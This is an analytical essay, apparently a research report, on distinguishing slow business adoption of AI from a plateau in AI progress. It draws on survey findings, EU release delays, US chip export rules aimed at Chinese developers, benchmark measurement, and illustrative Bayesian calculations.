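Waiting is the better choice for the firm as long as the chance of a better system is more than about one in six (0.14 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.17). If no better system appears, the firm can decide not to install anything and lose nothing.

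*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) gives a more general version of this argument. In its model, a firm can install a system, wait, or run a pilot that teaches it how to use AI. The choice between installing and waiting depends largely on the share of later improvements an installed system can absorb without another expensive installation. If we ignore what firms learn along the way, faster progress favours waiting when the probability that a later installation will pay off exceeds that share.

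In the invented case, installing a system now would be as good as waiting if the system could absorb about 79 percent of the improvement. Tewari gives a similar example in arbitrary units. When an installed system can absorb 20 percent of later improvement, installing now is worth −0.098, waiting is worth 0.014 and running a pilot is worth 0.117. At 80 percent, installing now is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Tewari, who invests in AI companies, chose these numbers to illustrate the theory and did not estimate them from real firms.

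If many firms wait for better models, they will install fewer systems when AI is improving quickly than when it has stalled, and slow adoption will be evidence against a plateau. However, a firm that believed exaggerated promises about next year's model would also wait, so its delay would show only that it expected progress.

Waiting for better models cannot explain why a firm uses no AI at all. A ChatGPT subscription costs about $20 a month and needs no large installation, and subscribers can move to a better model when it comes out. Developers who pay for each use of a model can also switch quickly. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, moved to the newest one within two months.

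The argument fits custom tools better. An executive at a financial company told the NANDA researchers that his firm was comparing five AI systems and that switching would be too expensive once it had taught one of them its procedures. But waiting for better models was not among the five main barriers in NANDA's survey, though some firms may have had it in mind when they reported the top barrier, an unwillingness to adopt new tools.

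### Firms that stopped because of the models

The second most common barrier in NANDA's survey was concern about the quality of the model's output. Challapally and colleagues still conclude that model quality does not seem to explain why some firms succeed and others fail. They blame a "learning gap", which Kahn explained in Fortune as people and organisations not understanding how to use the tools.

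The report, however, mostly uses the phrase to mean that the tools do not learn. Users complained that the systems did not adapt to feedback, needed the same background information every time and broke down in unusual cases. These are technical limits, and Patel also thought AI workers lacked the ability to learn on the job. Investors who took the report as criticism of AI itself therefore read it more accurately than Kahn's correction suggests.

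Other complaints were about particular products, not the models inside them. One lawyer's firm had paid $50,000 for a contract-analysis tool, but she preferred to draft with ChatGPT because its answers were better. The seller claimed that its tool used the same underlying technology; if so, the tool's design was at fault. But the lawyer did not trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts, because it forgot clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes.

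Some companies gave up on AI after trying it on customers. The payments company Klarna planned to use AI for most of its customer service, then began hiring people again after reports of poor quality and dissatisfied customers. Mousicos also cites an S&P Global survey in which the share of companies that had abandoned most of their generative AI pilots rose from 17 percent to 42 percent in a year. Many of these companies may have been right that the tools they tried were not good enough, although models improved during the same year.

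The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. The agents still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer jobs, so a firm that needed dependable help with a full day's work had good reason to reject them.

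Firms may also cite a legal risk when the underlying problem is technical. Peck reports that banks worry about having to pay if an agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer does not want. That risk would be much smaller if agents almost never made that mistake.

Many who say that the models are not the problem have something to gain from that view. NANDA develops software meant to fix the tools' failure to learn. Costa, who argues that the main obstacle is fitting AI into a company's systems, works for a firm that sells this service. Anthropic blamed "natural resistance to change within organizations" in its share offering documents. Managers who blame the models also have an interest in doing so, since they may otherwise have to blame themselves.

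Costa's argument also shows why we can't infer the cause of failure from a success rate. He describes six stages that a project must pass, from choosing a model to earning a return. If 60 percent of the projects that reach each stage pass it, only 0.6⁶, or about 5 percent, pass all six. This matches the famous number, and it would be the same whether the model worked perfectly or its mistakes caused half of the failures at each stage.

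NANDA asked people to rate from 1 to 10 how often they met each barrier, which records opinions about the cause without testing them. A firm can test the cause by saving the cases its pilot got wrong and running them on each new model. If a newer model handles them correctly in the same software, the old model was at fault and the technology has improved at that firm's own work. If newer models keep making the same mistakes, either the firm's own system is flawed or AI is not improving at that task.

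## Evidence that separates slow adoption from slow progress

A firm can measure progress by rerunning its failed cases on each new model. Observers in the six cases could sometimes measure progress directly too, and the results often differed from what people had concluded from the obstacles to adoption.

| Case | Friction | What observers concluded | What direct measures showed | What the friction did |
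|---|---|---|---|---|
| New medicines after 1962 | Regulatory | The law had cut innovation, or the easy discoveries had run out | New drugs per research dollar fell 5.9-fold in the United States and 2.8-fold in Britain | Made an existing slowdown worse |
| Expert systems | Technical and economic | AI as a whole had failed | Rules took more and more work to maintain, while chess and speech programs improved | Revealed the limit of one method and hid progress in others |
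| Telecommunications | Economic | The technology had failed with the companies | Capacity per fibre grew a hundredfold in four years, then tenfold in eight | Hid progress, then probably helped to slow it |
| Driverless cars | Regulatory, economic and technical | The cars were decades away | 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but repeated errors at freeway work zones | Hid progress, revealed a limit and slowed learning |
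| GPT-5 | Disappointed users | AI was hitting a wall | A time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 5 minutes for GPT-4 | Hid progress, at least on tasks with clear answers |
| Business use of language models | Organisational, economic and technical | AI was overrated | Agents could do half-hour programming tasks but had trouble with longer jobs | Revealed limits of current tools, but not how fast they were improving |

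These six cases are well-documented disputes, not a random sample of technologies, so they cannot show how often friction means that a technology has stalled. Technologies that failed quietly leave fewer records, so the table probably includes too few dead ends. Estimating that rate would require listing every technology that met a serious delay in a given period and following each one, including the forgotten ones.

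Five kinds of evidence can help in a single case. Repeated direct tests are the strongest because they measure progress itself. Comparing places with different rules, or comparing use before and after a barrier falls, can show what held a product back. Comparing a delay with the usual delay for similar products is less informative. Checking whether friction reaches the inputs to research helps to predict future progress but provides little evidence about progress so far.

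### Testing successive versions at a fixed cost

The best way to find out whether a technology is improving is to give each new version the same tasks and the same budget. The tasks must be hard enough that the best version still fails many of them. If the technology has stopped improving, new versions will score about the same as old ones.

The budget matters because many AI models do better when they use more computing power on each answer. Suppose last year's model solves 40 percent of a set of problems at $1 per problem and 50 percent at $10. If a new model also solves 50 percent at $10, it is no better, although its developer could advertise a rise from 40 to 50 percent by comparing it with the old model's $1 result. It would be an improvement if the new model solved 50 percent at $1, a tenth of the old price.

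The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Someone who followed only models without reasoning would have seen less than half the progress. But reasoning models usually use more computing power per answer, so some of the difference might disappear if the models were compared at the same cost.

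A plateau would also take time to show up in such an index. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals for several leading models of 2024 and 2025 are about 3 to 5 points wide, equal to two and a half to four months of progress at 14 points a year. One disappointing release could therefore reflect measurement error, but a year of flat scores from several developers would be hard to explain that way.

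Direct tests can hide steady progress once they are saturated, because scores near the maximum have little room to rise. They can also suggest progress during a plateau if they are contaminated, meaning that test questions are in a model's training data and the model may have memorised the answers. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers have documented contamination in widely used tests, and recommend keeping some questions secret, adding new ones every month, or having a program generate a fresh test each time.

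These precautions do not help if a test leaves out the work people care about, such as open-ended research.

### Comparing the same product under different rules

When a company sells a product in one place and withholds it in another, the product's abilities are unlikely to be the reason. AI developers have many times released models later in the European Union than in the United States.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States. Regulation, usually data protection law, appeared to be the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Models that handle images, sound or video were more affected than text-only models.

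The clearest example is Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which ranked first on Epoch AI's index when it came out. Europeans had to wait 71 days to use it on Anthropic's website, but European software developers could use it through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day. Since developers in the same countries already had the same model, the delay cannot have been due to what it could do.

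Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of the law's text from the effect of its enforcement. GovAI's researchers think the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and were slower to explain how it applied to language models.

Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, wrote that EU data protection rules were stalling AI adoption, but the study measured release dates, not the number of users. Most models reached Europe on time, so late releases can explain only a small part of any difference in use. The companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or Britain in the first five months of 2026.

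The study's evidence about causes is weaker than its evidence about dates. The researchers worked from public sources and call their judgements tentative. Companies may also blame a rule for a delay they would have had anyway. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU, far more than the average for the four companies. All four faced the same law, so a company's own choices must also matter. In nine cases the main cause seemed to be something other than regulation, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

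A dispute over Apple's new voice assistant shows how hard it can be to assign blame for a delay. In June 2026, Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* announced that Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's release, though Europeans would get it on Macs. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest technology platforms to give competitors equal access. The European Commission replied that nothing in the act prevented the launch and that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" (Kelvin Chan, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026).

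Whoever was right, the delay is poor evidence about how well Siri AI works, since Apple was willing to offer it on European Macs. Some engineering may still have been missing. Apple said it needed a safe way to give competing assistants access to users' data, and that it had proposed introducing one over 18 months. The lack of one would be a technical obstacle to release, but it wouldn't limit what Siri AI itself can do.

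Comparing places can explain a delay without showing whether the technology is improving. If AI had stopped improving, Europeans might still wait 71 days for each new model, but it would be no better than the last one. The comparison also fails when a rule in one place affects development everywhere, as the American drug law may have done in Britain.

Access to a technology can get worse while the technology improves. GovAI's researchers report that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. People who judged AI by the models they could use would have thought it had got worse. The researchers also suggest that American security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

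### Removing a barrier while the product stays the same

If use of an unchanged product rises soon after a barrier is removed, the barrier was probably one reason adoption was slow. If use barely changes, either another barrier remains or people do not find the product useful.

Suppose a bank bans an AI model at one of its two offices, then lifts the ban. Over the next three months, regular use at that office rises from 5 to 35 percent of staff, mostly people who had used it with special permission or against the rules. At the other office, which never had a ban, regular use rises from 30 to 33 percent. Use at the first office would probably have risen by about 3 points without the change, so ending the ban accounts for about 27 of the 30 points. The two thirds of staff who still do not use the model regularly must have other reasons.

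This test is better for explaining how many people use a product now than how fast it is improving. A model that stopped improving two years ago could still gain many users when a ban ends.

Delayed European releases could provide a larger test. According to Lagercrantz, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, OpenAI eventually launched ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in Europe, and Apple brought Apple Intelligence features to European Macs before a planned launch on iPhones and iPads. If Europeans then adopted these features as quickly as Americans had, the delay would explain most of the earlier gap in use. If Europeans ignored them while Americans kept using them, poor language support or different habits would be a more likely explanation. If Americans had also stopped using them, the features were probably not very good. Researchers would need usage figures from both places,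 which companies rarely publish in enough detail.

It is also hard to find cases where a barrier to adoption is removed while the product stays the same. Companies update online software constantly, so Europeans who get a feature a year late often get a better version than the first Americans did. Use of reasoning models rose sharply when OpenAI started choosing them for ChatGPT users, but GPT-5 came out at the same time, so some of the rise may have come from a better model.

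Sometimes a barrier is removed because the product has improved. If California lets Waymo's driverless cars back on freeways, the cars should have improved first, so a later rise in freeway rides would not show that the ban had been unnecessary.

### Comparing the delay with the usual lag

A delay is weak evidence of a fault in a product if similar products usually take as long. Euronews (2025) reported that major technology products typically reach the EU three to five months after the United States, and sometimes nearly a year later. Claude 3 Opus reached the European public a little over two months after its US release, which is shorter than the typical delay. A delay several times longer than usual would be a better reason to look for a fault in the product.

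People may not have been slow to adopt AI. Bengio and colleagues found that it had spread faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week by early 2026. In some countries more than half the population used it, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10 percent. The same models were improving in all this time, so the difference between countries must have causes other than the pace of progress, such as income, language and Internet access.

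The result depends heavily on which technologies count as similar. A personal computer cost thousands of dollars, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, so chatbots ought to spread faster. A free messaging app would be a fairer comparison for casual use of ChatGPT. The electrification of factories, which took decades, is a closer comparison for a company rebuilding its work around AI.

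If a comparison includes only technologies that eventually spread widely, their average delay before adoption will make almost any slow start look normal, even for a product that will never work.

If a technology stops improving, its use might grow quickly at first and then fall behind that of similar technologies, because people who tried it would see no reason to return. But falling prices can keep adoption normal even after improvement stops, so comparing adoption with that of similar technologies can mainly show that a delay is ordinary enough to explain without a plateau.

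### Rules on use and rules on inputs

New York requires a person behind the wheel, so Waymo can't carry passengers there without a driver. This rule limits use of the technology, but Waymo's engineers can still improve the software elsewhere. A rule that took away their test cars or computers would affect the research itself by limiting its inputs, meaning the money, equipment, data and people that researchers need.

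Some rules slow both adoption and progress. The 1962 drug law controlled clinical trials as well as sales. EU data protection law can delay the release of a model, and it also limits the personal data that companies may use for training. In fields where developers learn from use, such as driverless cars, even a rule that only restricts use can reduce what they learn.

In November 2026, the United States adopted a rule that limits Chinese access to advanced AI chips, one of the main inputs to AI research. American export controls have banned the sale of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, but some Chinese companies rented the same chips in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, says in its press release (BIS (2026)) that the new rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the restrictions.

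Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. One Nvidia H100, a leading chip from 2022, counts for about 15,800, so around 760 would reach the limit. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by spreading chips over several sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

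Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company said it expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The president of Tencent, another large Chinese developer, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay Tencent's next models (Chan Ho-him, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

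Doubling the time between releases does not necessarily halve the rate of progress. If Moonshot released a model every six months and each scored 10 points higher on some test than the last, its models would gain 20 points a year. If it released one model a year and still gained 10 points each time, its progress would halve. But if the extra six months let its researchers gain 20 points per release, progress would not slow. Testing the new models is the only way to tell which has happened.

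The effect will also vary between companies. Chan Ho-him cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented overseas chips could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. If a company growing at that rate lost a third of its computing power, it would be set back by three to three and a half months of growth. A company that does most of its training abroad would lose much more.

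Not every recent Chinese delay is due to the chip rule. Z.AI, a competitor of Moonshot, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. One person told The Business Times that this was partly because American companies had made their models harder to distill. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, so Z.AI had lost a source of training data. The chip rule could now delay the release until early 2027 or later.

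### Whether Chinese models have kept up

The record so far gives some reason to doubt that chip controls will severely slow Chinese AI progress. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lag would grow by a month every month if Chinese models stopped improving, so a constant lag while American models improve means that Chinese models are improving at the same pace.

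Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show a similar pattern, since many of the best are Chinese. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Moonshot model from October 2026 matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated computer networks. Using a broader range of tests, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

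Other tests have shown a larger gap. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on British and American tests of hacking ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. Three months earlier, Caixin Global (2026) had reported a gap of 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford University's AI Index. These results come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap widened over those three months.

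Even with a single test, the lag depends on how researchers measure it. For example, if a Chinese model scores 150 in October, and the leading American models scored 148 in March and 152 in June, the lag is seven months measured from the March model and four measured from the June model. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's results and measure the distance between the lines. This avoids choosing between the two models, but a sudden change may not show in the line until several more models have appeared.

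More importantly, none of these results tests the new rule, because Chinese companies achieved them while they could still rent advanced chips abroad. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports that Kimi K3 came close to leading American models with comparatively little computing power, but also that Moonshot faced allegations of improper distillation and use of restricted Nvidia chips. If the allegations are true, Moonshot got around the controls, so Kimi K3 doesn't show how well a company can do without the chips.

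Chinese companies may find substitutes. The chip analysts SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China (summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). They think Chinese companies may train models at home and run them in foreign data centres. Tencent's president said that Chinese chips were improving very fast. Z.AI says that a new design allows its GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, to match models about three to four times its size, but its larger model is late, which gives it a reason to make this claim.

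The controls may move computing power between countries instead of reducing the world's supply. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. If they succeed, Chinese progress could slow while American companies gain access to more chips, and the world's best models might not be affected.

The effect of the rule should become clearer during 2027, after the licence deadline passes and companies train new models without their overseas chips. If Chinese models fall further behind while American ones keep improving, the loss of chips is a likely cause. If models in both countries level off, the cause is probably something they share, such as a limit in their methods. A fall in Chinese scores could still have several causes, since American companies are also restricting distillation.

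### Combining the evidence for September 2025

In September 2025, the evidence on whether AI had reached a plateau included a pause in business adoption, a fall in technology shares in August, and a time horizon for GPT-5 that was on trend or slightly above it. Bayes' theorem can combine such evidence by multiplying the prior odds by one likelihood ratio for each observation.

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an observer thought beforehand that there was a 20 percent chance of a plateau, so the odds were 0.25. Weak adoption is a little more likely if there is a plateau, so it gets a ratio of 1.3. Falling share prices have many other causes and get 1.1. A time horizon on trend is five times as likely if progress continues, which gives a ratio of 0.2:

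posterior odds = 0.25 × 1.3 × 1.1 × 0.2 = 0.0715

This puts the probability of a plateau at about 7 percent. The direct measurement outweighs the other two observations, although both point towards a plateau. It does not rule out a plateau, partly because one that had only just begun would hardly have affected the results yet.

Some readers will trust METR's results less. Fithian's analysis, for example, suggests that time horizons could have hidden a moderate slowdown before GPT-5. Changing only the last ratio gives these results:

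| How informative the time horizons seem | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence of progress | 0.2 | 7% |
| Moderate evidence | 0.5 | 15% |
| Weak evidence | 0.8 | 22% |
| No evidence at all | 1.0 | 26% |

An observer who ignores the time horizons puts the probability of a plateau at 26 percent, only 6 points above the starting estimate. If the ratio for these direct measurements is below about 0.7, the observer ends up thinking a plateau less likely than before. A plateau becomes more likely than not only if the measurements favour it by a ratio of at least 2.8.

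The result also depends on the starting estimate. A sceptic who began at 50 percent and accepted the original three ratios would end at 22 percent. These figures are not forecasts for later years. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still considered it plausible that a shortage of data or energy would cause AI progress to slow or plateau by 2030.

Multiplying ratios works only if each one measures what an observation adds to the evidence already counted. The claim that 95 percent of AI pilots fail appeared in many articles in August 2025, but they all relied on the same report. If a reader saw it in five articles and multiplied by 1.3 each time, the estimate would rise from 20 to 48 percent. The last four articles should each have had a ratio of 1, because they contained no new evidence about pilots.

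The fall in share prices was partly a reaction to that report, so an observer who had already counted the report should give the fall a ratio closer to 1. The correction barely matters here, since leaving out the share prices lowers the final estimate only from 7 to 6 percent.

Evidence of progress can also be counted twice. Many AI benchmarks test similar programming skills, and developers may train their models for several of them at once. If the observer treated a second programming benchmark as independent and gave it another ratio of 0.2, the estimate would fall to 1.4 percent, which is far too low if both tests have the same faults. Sarma and colleagues advise combining several imperfect measures. This works best when the measures are likely to fail for different reasons. For example, the observer could combine a programming test, freelance projects judged by people, and a company's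 own record of the cases its AI got wrong.
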